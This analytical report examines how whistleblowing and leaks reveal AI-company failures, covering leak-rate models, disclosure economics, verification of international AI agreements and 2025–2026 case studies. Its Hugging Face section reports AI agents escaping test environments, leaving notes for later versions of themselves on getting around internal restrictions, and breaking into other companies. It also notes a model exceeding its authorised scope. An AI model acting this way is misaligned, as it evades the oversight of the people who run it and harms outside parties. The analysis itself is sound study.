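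To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each one came out, and solved for p. He chose high figures for the number of people and the duration, which lowers his estimate of p.

| Secret | People who could have exposed it | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
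| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest of the three rates for his forecasts. At that rate, about 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% chance of exposure. His choice was generous to the conspiracy theorists he was arguing against, but such a low rate makes silence almost worthless as evidence about an AI project. With 200 insiders, the chance of a disclosure within three years would be 0.25%, and three years without one would leave a 20% suspicion practically unchanged. At the FBI rate, which is still only a quarter of the invented rate of 0.001, the chance would be 14% and the suspicion would fall to 18%.

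### What is wrong with the estimate

All three secrets in Grimes's sample came out. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so the sample may be biased. The effect could be large. Suppose 30 secret projects, each with 500 insiders, run for six years, and insiders expose three of them. Someone who knew only about those three and assumed, like Grimes, that each had a 50% chance of exposure would estimate a leak rate of about 231 in a million per insider per year. The true rate, with 10% of projects exposed, would be about 35 in a million. Grimes accepts that his sample may be biased, but thinks his cautious choices elsewhere more than make up for it.

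Hagen also argues that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people know its secrets. The 30,000 figure for PRISM is the agency's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew about the programme, the rate would be 100 times as high, and the chance of a disclosure within three years among 200 insiders at an AI company would be 22%. Anyone who uses Grimes's lowest rate should therefore count the AI company's whole staff, not only those who know the secret.

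A disclosure also has to convince somebody. Others had reported the agency's surveillance before Edward Snowden did. Hagen recounts that Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Two of the agency's own employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. If outsiders believe only one disclosure in four, the invented rate of 0.001 falls to 0.00025, and the chance that they learn the secret from 200 insiders within three years falls from 45% to 14%.

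The duration of the Tuskegee study is also open to dispute. Grimes counts from 1947, on the grounds that the study became unethical once doctors knew penicillin cured syphilis. Hagen counts from the study's start in 1932, because the officials were deceiving the men from the beginning. Hagen's start date gives a duration of 40 years instead of 25 and lowers the estimate to 2.6 in a million. The study is also an odd example of a secret, since the researchers published their results in medical journals.

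Grimes's model treats insiders as independent and, in his main calculations, keeps p constant. But colleagues influence each other, and the same fear can silence all of them. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that each insider discloses at a rate of 0.002 a year, and a 50% chance that fear of the company's security team keeps them all silent permanently. The average rate is still 0.001, but three silent years with 200 insiders now lower the suspicion from 20% to only 14%. Further silence could not bring it below 11%, because frightened insiders would never speak.

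The paper made a mathematical error for groups that change in size. A reader, nmrqip (2016), noted in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that some of Grimes's curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because a secret stays exposed once it is out. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* by adding up the yearly rate over the life of the secret. His conclusions did not change, because they rested on groups of constant size.

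The corrected method suits AI companies, where staff numbers can grow quickly, because it uses the total number of years for which people have known the secret. A project with 50 insiders in its first year, 150 in its second and 400 in its third has 600 person-years, the same as 200 insiders over three years. People who leave the company still count because they still know the secret. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, also allowed the number of insiders to grow, but used the same low leak rate as before.

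Better estimates of p would not help much with secrets that very few people know. The philosopher Ryan Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. A bad test result that only five people have seen is a secret of this kind. At the invented rate, the chance that one of them discloses it within three years is 1.5%.

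### When a company's silence gives it away

Even without a leak, outsiders can ask a company to publish what it knows. The economist Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and Sanford Grossman, in another paper that year, argued that a company that refuses may reveal that the information is unfavorable.

Suppose every AI company has tested its model for safety on a scale from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. Each company wants to look as safe as possible, and can publish its real score or say nothing, but cannot publish a false one. If all the companies said nothing, outsiders would assume an average score of 50. A company with a score of 80 would then look safer if it published, and so would every other company above 50.

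Once those companies publish, outsiders know that the silent ones scored below 50 and assume an average of 25, so the companies between 25 and 50 do better by publishing. The average for the rest then falls to 12.5, and the companies above that publish as well. This continues until only a company with the worst possible score has no reason to publish, a process economists call unravelling.

Unravelling requires outsiders to notice a missing score and treat it with suspicion. Publishing must also not harm the company. If publishing is as bad for a company as losing 10 points, for example because the test report would help competitors or criminals, companies that score below 20 stay silent. A company that scores exactly 20 does equally well either way, because publishing leaves it with the equivalent of 10 points, and if it stays silent, outsiders assume it scored 10, the average of the scores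 below 20.

In 1985, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed that companies can also stay silent when outsiders do not know whether they have anything to disclose. Suppose only 300 of 400 companies have tested their models. The other 100 have no score and cannot prove that they have none. If their models are as safe on average as the others, outsiders would estimate their score at 50.

In this case, companies that score below about 33 keep quiet. There are 100 of them, with an average score of about 17. Together with the 100 companies that have not run the test, they form a silent group with an average of about 33. Outsiders cannot tell the two kinds apart, so a company that scored 15 looks more than twice as safe as it is.

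### How a whistleblower weakens the cover

Suppose a whistleblower exposes half of the bad scores that companies try to hide. The table below shows the results for the same example, first with no penalty for companies that get caught, and then with a loss of trust worth 20 points.

| | Companies hide scores below | Share of all scores that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No whistleblowers | 33 | 33% |
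| Whistleblowers expose half, no penalty | 39 | 19% |
| Whistleblowers expose half, penalty of 20 points | 21 | 10% |

If there is no penalty for hiding a score, whistleblowing leads more companies to try to hide theirs. Whistleblowers expose some of the worst scores, so the companies that are still silent look better, and silence becomes more attractive to a company that scored 35. Outsiders still see more scores than they would without whistleblowers. But whistleblowing leads companies to publish more voluntarily only if hiding a bad result is worse for them than publishing it.

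An insider can also remove a company's cover by revealing that it ran the test, without revealing the score. The company can then no longer pass for one that has not run the test, so the original argument for unravelling applies to it. Many more people usually know that a test took place than know the result, so the company would find this disclosure harder to trace. A law requiring every company to run the test would have a similar effect, since everyone would know that a score existed.

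### Watching for secret projects abroad

Like Dye's companies with no test score, a government that says it has no secret AI project cannot easily prove that it has nothing to disclose. This makes it hard for rival countries to agree on limits to AI development. Several researchers have proposed using whistleblowers and staff interviews to check whether countries comply.

Two papers on verifying international AI agreements differ in how much they expect from whistleblowers and interviews. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that both are likely to be effective and that staff could confirm or contradict a country's claims about its AI models, development practices and chip production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is more reserved. It focuses on projects that use thousands of AI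 chips for several months and describes six layers of checks, three of which depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and much of that technology does not exist yet. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but the paper calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The effectiveness of interviews depends on whether accomplices can lie without being caught.

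Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, but whistleblowing and interviews seem closely linked, since someone too loyal or frightened to report a project will probably also lie about it when interviewed. Interviews then add little to a whistleblower programme, just as a direct route to the chief executive adds little if it fails to pass on the same awkward warnings as the chain of command. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages or follow payments even if everyone on the project is loyal.

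*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) deals with the harder problem of checking whether a country has stopped certain kinds of AI research. It lists 28 mechanisms and ranks whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. Scher, who works at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based the ranking on his informal judgement of costs and benefits, not on a test. The ranking is compatible with the doubts of Baker and colleagues, because the best available method may still miss most projects.

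Scher proposes secure and anonymous channels, asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family, and financial rewards. He models the rewards on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government project is unlikely to pay a fine, so the countries in the agreement would probably have to fund the rewards themselves. That could be worthwhile, because if rewards and asylum made each insider ten times as likely to talk, 20 insiders would be as likely to expose a project as 200 without them. But large rewards would attract people with invented stories, so inspectors would need a way to check what they were told.

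For interviews, Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at a facility. He suggests a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. This could protect a researcher from a bullying inspector, but few researchers would admit to working on a secret government project in front of an official of that government.

Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions of a company regularly sign a statement that it is doing no banned research. This would take little effort, but he expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. It might still help at an ordinary company, because an employee who had to sign a false statement could no longer ignore the banned research.

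### Why research is harder to spot than a data centre

A large data centre takes up land and needs a lot of power and chips. Even so, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than rely on finding secret data centres. They note that developers may be able to spread the training of one model across many smaller sites.

Research leaves even less evidence. Scher cites an estimate by Barnett that researchers developed about half the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the most capable models eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. Researchers also tend to write down their ideas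 and results, so a search of their files could find evidence of their work.

Until they need more chips, the best evidence may be what a few people know. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. He guesses that a ban would cut effort on such research to 1–10% of its earlier level. The people who carried on would be few and probably committed, so both N and r would be low for the projects that inspectors most wanted to find.

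A potential whistleblower also has to recognise that the research is illegal. An electrician can see a building full of chips that is on no official list, but a researcher may have to decide whether a small change to a training method counts as banned research or routine maintenance. Scher leaves open where an agreement would draw that line, though he recommends teaching researchers the rules and how to report a violation.

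### When AI systems do the research

Scher writes that frontier developers are trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, although people remain important to it. He expects AI to do substantially more of this work within the next several years. AI systems might be doing much or all of the research by the time an international agreement took effect.

This could remove many of the witnesses. If a project that once needed 200 people needs only 20, the chance of a disclosure within three years falls from 45% to 6% at the invented rate. The remaining 20 may also be less willing to talk than the average employee, because a company would probably keep the people it trusted most and a leaker would be easier to identify in a smaller group. If their rate were half as high, the chance would fall to 3%.

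The number of witnesses may not fall in proportion to the work that AI systems take over, because a company might keep all its researchers and start more projects. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and a 95% chance that at least one of them discloses something within three years. If it goes from 5 projects with 200 people each to 50 projects with 20 each, that chance stays the same, but the chance that someone on a particular project discloses something falls from 45% to 6%. A regulator might then hear a lot about the company without learning anything about its most dangerous project.

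Automation also creates new ways to check on research. Scher notes that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than close monitoring of people. Inspectors could use software to search an AI system's instructions and output for signs of banned research. But AI systems are easy to copy, and inspectors would miss a copy running on chips they didn't know about.

Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A refusal would slow a secret project but wouldn't alert outsiders. A government determined to cheat could also train a system that did not refuse.

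Scher argues that once AI systems can do the research by themselves, a secret project needs only computing power, not human experts. The remaining witnesses might be the technicians who maintain the chips. They could tell an inspector where the data centre is, but perhaps not what the AI systems inside it are working on.

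## What reports and leaks have changed at AI companies

When someone at an AI company reports a danger or leaks a document, outsiders can often see what the company did next, but not whether it would have done the same thing anyway. A company that changes a product a week after a leak may have been planning the change for months.

For every case, it helps to ask what people inside knew, who received the information, which decision was still open, what changed, and whether it would have changed anyway. The last question is the hardest, but answering the others makes it easier. A disclosure cannot have caused a decision that the company had already made. It is also unlikely to have caused one if the decision-makers learned nothing new from it and faced no new pressure because of it.

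### Causing a decision and revealing one

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The staff who ran the tests had evidently passed the results to people with the power to stop the release, and those people stopped it before the article appeared, so the article did not cause the decision.

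The article may not have come from a leak, since executives have a reason to let people know they put safety before a launch date. An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar point openly in October, in a statement that The Indian Express quoted: "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

In August 2025, Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules, a 200-page internal document that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual exchanges with minors. AIWI says that Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had approved them. An employee who objected through the usual channels would have been complaining to people who had already accepted the rules. Parents and legislators did not know about the rules and could learn of them only through a disclosure outside the company.

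Meta confirmed to Reuters that the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them, though it did not change some other passages Reuters had asked about. About two weeks after the article appeared, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to talk to teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance. AIWI adds that 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and that the Senate opened an investigation.

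By Meta's own account, the reporters' questions led it to remove the passages before Reuters had published anything. Meta called the passages mistakes, so it might eventually have removed them without those questions. But they had already passed several internal reviews, and there is little reason to think another review was about to catch them. This case offers the best evidence in this section that a leak changed a safety decision.

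Most cases fall somewhere in between. Let p₁ be the probability that a company changes course after a disclosure, and p₀ the probability that it would have done so without one. If the disclosure never makes a change less likely, the probability that a change which follows it is due to it is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a company withdraws a flawed product 80% of the time after a leak. The leak is responsible for a quarter of those withdrawals if the company would have withdrawn the product 60% of the time anyway, and for 94% of them if it would have done so only 5% of the time. Nobody can observe the probability of withdrawal without a leak, p₀, in a single case, but the order of events and the other pressures on the company give some idea of it. A disclosure can also bring forward a change that would have come later, which matters if people are at risk in the meantime.

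### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. In February 2026, according to the Canadian authorities, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

After the system flagged the account, about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that management decided against it. Fortune (2026), which also draws on the Journal, says that the group itself made the decision. In The Decoder's account, staff made an internal report and their superiors turned it down, whereas in Fortune's, the staff may have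 agreed among themselves that the case did not meet the company's criteria.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and people who were at the school filed another 30 complaints in September. According to WXXI News' *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), many of the plaintiffs allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, and that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone under him overruled the recommendation. They make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff thinks is true but has not yet proved.

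Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him and that politics and public relations play no role. The statements WXXI News quotes do not address whether the investigators recommended a referral. British Columbia has also sued, claiming that OpenAI ignored its reviewers' advice, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

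OpenAI gave its version in a February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company had closed the account but had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for contacting the police. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

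Both sides' accounts imply that, eight months before the attack, the information reached people who could have called the police. They applied a rule under which the case did not qualify for referral. A referral might not have prevented the shooting, since nobody knows what the police would have done with it.

The Journal revealed the June decision after the attack, too late to change it, but the report affected later decisions. The Canadian government demanded changes and called OpenAI to a meeting, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. The letter lets readers separate what OpenAI had already changed from what it promised under pressure.

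OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting the police "several months ago", so the leak cannot have caused that change. Under the new criteria, a user's conversations can justify a referral even if they do not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it had closed in June. After the meeting, she promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, which the ministers had requested, get better at catching people who return after a ban, and direct users in distress to local help.

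Solomon also asked OpenAI to apply the new criteria to cases it had flagged in the past. This could matter more, because looser criteria alone do nothing about accounts that the company has already reviewed and closed. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon said that Sam Altman had agreed to the request, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm this. If OpenAI had gone back through its old cases when it changed the criteria, it would presumably have referred Van Rootselaar's account, perhaps before the shooting.

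It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the leak. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack to support their investigation, so the account would probably have become public eventually, and a school shooting would have put the company under pressure anyway. But the leak showed that staff had debated calling the police before the attack, which made it much harder for OpenAI to say that nobody could have known.

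### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, took much the same findings to several recipients in turn, so his case shows how each responded. He began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in November 2023 and found that it sometimes added harmful content to images when the request was harmless. CNBC later repeated his tests successfully, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

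Jones reported his findings to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and to the executives in charge of the tool. Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* recounts that he warned the company in December and that it refused to take the tool down. In January 2024 he published his concerns on LinkedIn, but removed the post when Microsoft's lawyers asked him to. He also wrote to US senators that month. In March he wrote to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and to Microsoft's board.

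By March, Jones had spent three months trying to get the problem fixed from inside Microsoft. The company replied that month that it had recommended he use its "robust internal reporting channels" (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft may have meant a different channel, but an employee who has already written to the office responsible for AI safety could reasonably think he had used the right one.

Copilot Designer was based on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, so the people who received his early reports could withdraw or restrict the product but may not have been able to correct the underlying fault. An engineer who reports a fault in a product built on another company's model may need both companies to act, but has a formal reporting channel at only one.

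Jones had wanted Microsoft to remove the tool from public use until it had better safeguards. AIWI reports that Microsoft never took it off the market but has since updated some of its safety features. Jones also kept his job, so his case shows employees that writing to a regulator doesn't always end a career.

Microsoft might have updated the features anyway, because companies often adjust the filters on image generators. But it had left the tool in place through months of internal complaints and made the updates after Jones went public, which suggests that outside attention had some effect. The timing does not show whether the regulator or the press had that effect, because CNBC reported on the March letters the day Jones sent them.

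### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would let verified adults have erotic conversations. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, opposed the plan, and OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. The company accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies, and it denies that her objections were the reason for the dismissal. Thubron reports in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that the accusation came from a male colleague, and that OpenAI also said she had made valuable contributions. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the dismissal followed a leave of absence.

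In March 2026, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. It is tempting to conclude that Beiermeister was right and that her warning worked in the end, but the company had several other reasons to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* both draw on a Financial Times report that describes them:

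- When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out.
- OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, and one adviser warned of a "sexy suicide coach".
- Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with little to gain.
- The system for guessing users' ages made too many mistakes. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10%, while The Decoder says that it took minors for adults in about 12% of cases.

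The age problem alone might have been enough to stop the launch. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week, so a 12% error rate would let through up to 12 million. OpenAI could discover that from its own tests, without anyone objecting. If these pressures had a 70% chance of stopping the launch without Beiermeister's objection, and her objection raised it to 75%, then by the formula above the chance that she made the difference would be only about 7%.

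She may have contributed more by persuading the engineers to measure the error rate or the advisers to object, but nothing public shows that she did. Sayidali and colleagues note that she had raised concerns about child safety, the problem the age checks later confirmed. If the executives had accepted those concerns then, OpenAI could have saved several months of work on a product it never released.

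The outcome is also weak evidence of why OpenAI dismissed her, since a company can come to agree with someone it dismissed for an unrelated reason, or retaliate against someone whose objection has no effect.

### An open letter and two resignations

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies released "Pacing the Frontier", a letter on slowing AI development. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development.

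The letter was about the direction of the whole industry, not a particular failure at one company. Its main new information was how many insiders were worried. A company can easily ignore or punish a single engineer who calls for a slowdown, but if it punished hundreds of signatories it would lose people it needs, so signing together is safer for each of them.

Three policy developments came before the letter, so it could not have caused them. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was considering a new regulator for AI models. On 21 July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before deployment, and on 23 July, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

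Other changes came later. By the time British Columbia sued OpenAI, some heads of AI companies had called for a global slowdown, according to Engadget. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times in September that the company had slowed some of its development. The letter may have helped executives say in public what their staff were already saying. But only a week before the letter, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack gave employees a reason to sign and executives a reason to slow down, so both could have happened even if the letter influenced no executives.

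Resignations are even harder to connect with a decision. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Financial Express notes that Anthropic later put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's leaders had talked publicly about such dangers for years, so Coxon may not have changed anyone's mind. Critics call such forecasts unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them.

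David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. He had helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He argued that AI companies need the layers of backup and slow planning that nuclear power plants and airports use, and that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards afterwards is no longer good enough. He considered the attack on Hugging Face typical of an industry that works so fast.

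Robinson aimed his essay at OpenAI's culture rather than at "specific rules or new laws", so he did not ask anyone to make a particular decision by a set date. OpenAI replied that it already makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can manage. Any effect the essay has, for example on legislators or on engineers choosing where to work, will probably be gradual. Meanwhile, OpenAI has lost an experienced critic who used to see the safety reports before each launch.

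### How the attack on Hugging Face came to light

The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself, although some OpenAI staff had had relevant information for weeks. This suggests that insiders' disclosures are not the usual way for the public to learn about a serious failure.

OpenAI's models were trying to break out of their test environments in May 2026. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May, 46 days before the attack began, the models had reached the open internet through a software vulnerability and an internal team had noticed. Among other signs, an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get around internal restrictions. Sabin (2026) concludes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

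According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Over the following weekend, OpenAI employees found clues in the company's logs, and the two companies spoke on about 20 July. OpenAI publicly took responsibility the next day.

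Employees had warned about the weakness that made the attack possible, though they are not reported to have warned of an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, reported in September that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier about weak monitoring of model tests. A fuller printing of the same article in DT Next adds that, according to the employees, executives dismissed the warnings in order to keep releases on schedule, and the company then took no extra security measures.

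An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The two employees did reach people with the authority to order more monitoring while there was still time. In its August report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and described plans to monitor models in development more closely. The employees had asked for much the same thing, but OpenAI announced it only after an attack on another company.

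A general warning about monitoring is easier to put off than a warning about a specific event. An executive who reads that tests need better oversight can agree and still wait until after the next launch to act. If the internal team's discovery in late May had reached the same executives with the emails attached, they would have had a concrete example of the general concern. No public evidence shows whether anyone connected the two.

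On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic announced that its own models had also broken into three companies during tests. OpenAI's embarrassment may have led Anthropic to check its records or to speak up before somebody else did. If so, Hugging Face's announcement led to a second disclosure without a whistleblower.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's six named cases

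The AI Whistleblower Initiative has published the best-known collection of AI whistleblowing cases, with 6 named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous disclosures. AIWI reports that "100% of cases resulted in company impact" among the named whistleblowers. Besides Jones and Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, they are:

| Whistleblower | Concern | Outcome that AIWI lists |
|---|---|---|
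| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Google ended the project |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Executives blocked her research on the risks of language models | Google changed its policies and the structure of its AI ethics work |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Facebook knew that its products harmed people and concealed it | New laws in the EU and the UK, and more public scrutiny |
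| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Unsafe driver-assistance features | Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles |

The 100% figure depends on a generous definition of company impact. AIWI counts increased scrutiny from the public or regulators, as well as changes to products and policies. Scrutiny can increase without the company changing anything. A named whistleblower whose case attracted no scrutiny would also be unlikely to appear in such a collection, so this definition nearly guarantees a figure of 100%.

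By a stricter count, the company changed something in five of the six cases. Google, Tesla and Microsoft all did, and OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement terms after Kokotajlo's refusal became public. The exception is Haugen's case, for which AIWI lists laws and scrutiny but no change that Facebook made. However, AIWI writes in its newsletter that every case led to some change at the company.

AIWI's accounts are also inconsistent. In its collection, AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with a significant influence on California's SB 53, but in its newsletter it acknowledges that the direct link to legislation is unknown. It also says in the newsletter that the named whistleblowers tried internal channels first, but the collection lists Haugen and Kokotajlo as having used only external ones. AIWI asked the whistleblowers to comment on drafts of their stories but did not contact the companies,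 so the stories mostly lack any reasons the companies had for thinking they would have acted anyway.

Even if all six companies had changed something, the whistleblowers might have had little to do with it, because large technology companies change their products and policies constantly. If each company had a 90% chance of making some relevant change within a few years anyway, the chance that all six would do so is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If each had only a 30% chance, the chance for all six falls to less than 0.1%. Changes at all six companies would therefore be strong evidence of the whistleblowers' influence only if companies rarely make such changes on their own. Google's decision to abandon a whole search engine project is closer to that kind of change than Microsoft's update to some safety features, but other Google staff also protested against the project, so Poulson was not solely responsible.

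The 16 anonymous cases look less successful. For example, AIWI says that xAI's safety team raised concerns internally about child sexual abuse material and that nobody acted on them. In three cases involving government or military work, the concerns came up only after the contract or deployment was under way. At that stage, the company can agree to an objection only by breaking a promise to a customer, which is harder than not signing in the first place.

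### Why public cases cannot give a success rate

AIWI chose the 22 cases it has published from more than 70 it found. A larger collection would also be limited to warnings that became public, because researchers can't find the others.

Suppose two AI companies each receive 100 internal warnings a year. Company A quietly acts on 80 of them and Company B on 20. At each company, five employees whose warnings had no effect go to the press, and the company then makes some change. Those five are a quarter of the ignored employees at Company A but about 6% at Company B, perhaps because staff there are more afraid.

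| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that the company quietly heeds | 80 | 20 |
| Warnings that it heeds only after publicity | 5 | 5 |
| Warnings that stay buried | 15 | 75 |
| Success rate among public cases | 100% | 100% |
| Success rate among all warnings | 85% | 25% |

A researcher who studied only the public cases could not distinguish the two companies. They would also conclude that internal warnings always fail at first, because everyone who went to the press had already raised their concerns internally without success.

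Cases that come to light through accidents have the opposite bias. After a disaster, journalists look for employees who saw it coming, as the New York Times did after the attack on Hugging Face. They find warnings that executives ignored, because when a warning prevents a disaster, there is nothing to investigate. A collection of such cases would suggest that warnings almost never succeed, even at Company A.

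Missing cases occasionally surface. OpenAI appears to have heeded a warning when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the public knows about that decision only because someone told the Wall Street Journal. The two employees' emails about monitoring would probably have remained private if OpenAI's agents had stayed out of other companies' systems. Nobody knows how many similar decisions and emails there are.

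To estimate a success rate, someone would have to record every warning when it arrives, before its outcome is known, and then follow all of them. A company could do this or let an auditor do it. Individual cases can still show what is possible. The emails at OpenAI show that a warning can reach the top of a company early enough to act on and change nothing, and Meta's rules show that a few questions from reporters can reverse what several internal reviews allowed.

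### The cases side by side

Tumbler Ridge has two rows in the table because the staff discussion and the later leak concerned different decisions.

| Case | What insiders knew | Who received it | Decision still open | What changed | Would it have changed anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Jones at Microsoft | An image generator added harmful content to harmless requests | Responsible-AI office and executives, then senators, a regulator and the board | Whether to keep the tool available | Microsoft updated some safety features | Possibly, but it had resisted for months |
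| Tumbler Ridge, staff discussion | A user had described gun violence | OpenAI's decision-makers, whose identity is in dispute | Whether to call the police | OpenAI closed the account but did not call | It did not change |
| Tumbler Ridge, leak | OpenAI had decided not to call the police | The press, then Canadian ministers | How to handle future and past cases | Police contacts, better detection and perhaps a review of old cases | Partly, since OpenAI had already loosened its criteria |
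| Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI | Adult mode could put children at risk | OpenAI's leadership | Whether to launch | OpenAI shelved the launch two months after dismissing her | Probably |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Chatbots could have romantic exchanges with minors | Reuters | Whether to keep the rules | Meta removed the passages and restricted chats with teenagers | Probably not soon |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | OpenAI's decision-makers, then the press | Whether to release it, but only before the press report | OpenAI shelved the release | Yes, the decision came before the report |
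| "Pacing the Frontier" | Many insiders wanted the option to slow down | The US government and the public | How fast to develop AI | Some executives called for a slowdown | Probably, because of the Hugging Face attack |
| Jacob Coxon and David Robinson | Their own judgement of the dangers and the culture | The public | None in particular | Nothing that anyone can trace to them | Not applicable |
| Emails before the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI monitored its tests too weakly | Top executives | Whether to add monitoring | Nothing until after the attack | The attack led to the change |

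## How leaks can make safety decisions worse

Leaks could make later safety decisions worse. People who expect leaks may write less openly, and companies that suffer them may tell fewer employees what is going on. Leaks can also spur on competitors or spread false alarms. But a leak can improve a safety decision, as when Meta removed the passages about romantic role-play from its chatbot rules after reporters asked about them.

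### Less candid discussion

Suppose a tester privately thinks there is a 15% chance that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The argument that leaks harm candour has three steps:

1. The tester expects that anything in the safety review might end up in a newspaper.
2. An estimate of 15% could look alarming out of context, or foolish if it turned out to be wrong, so the tester words it vaguely or leaves it out.
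3. The person who decides on the release therefore knows less than the tester does.

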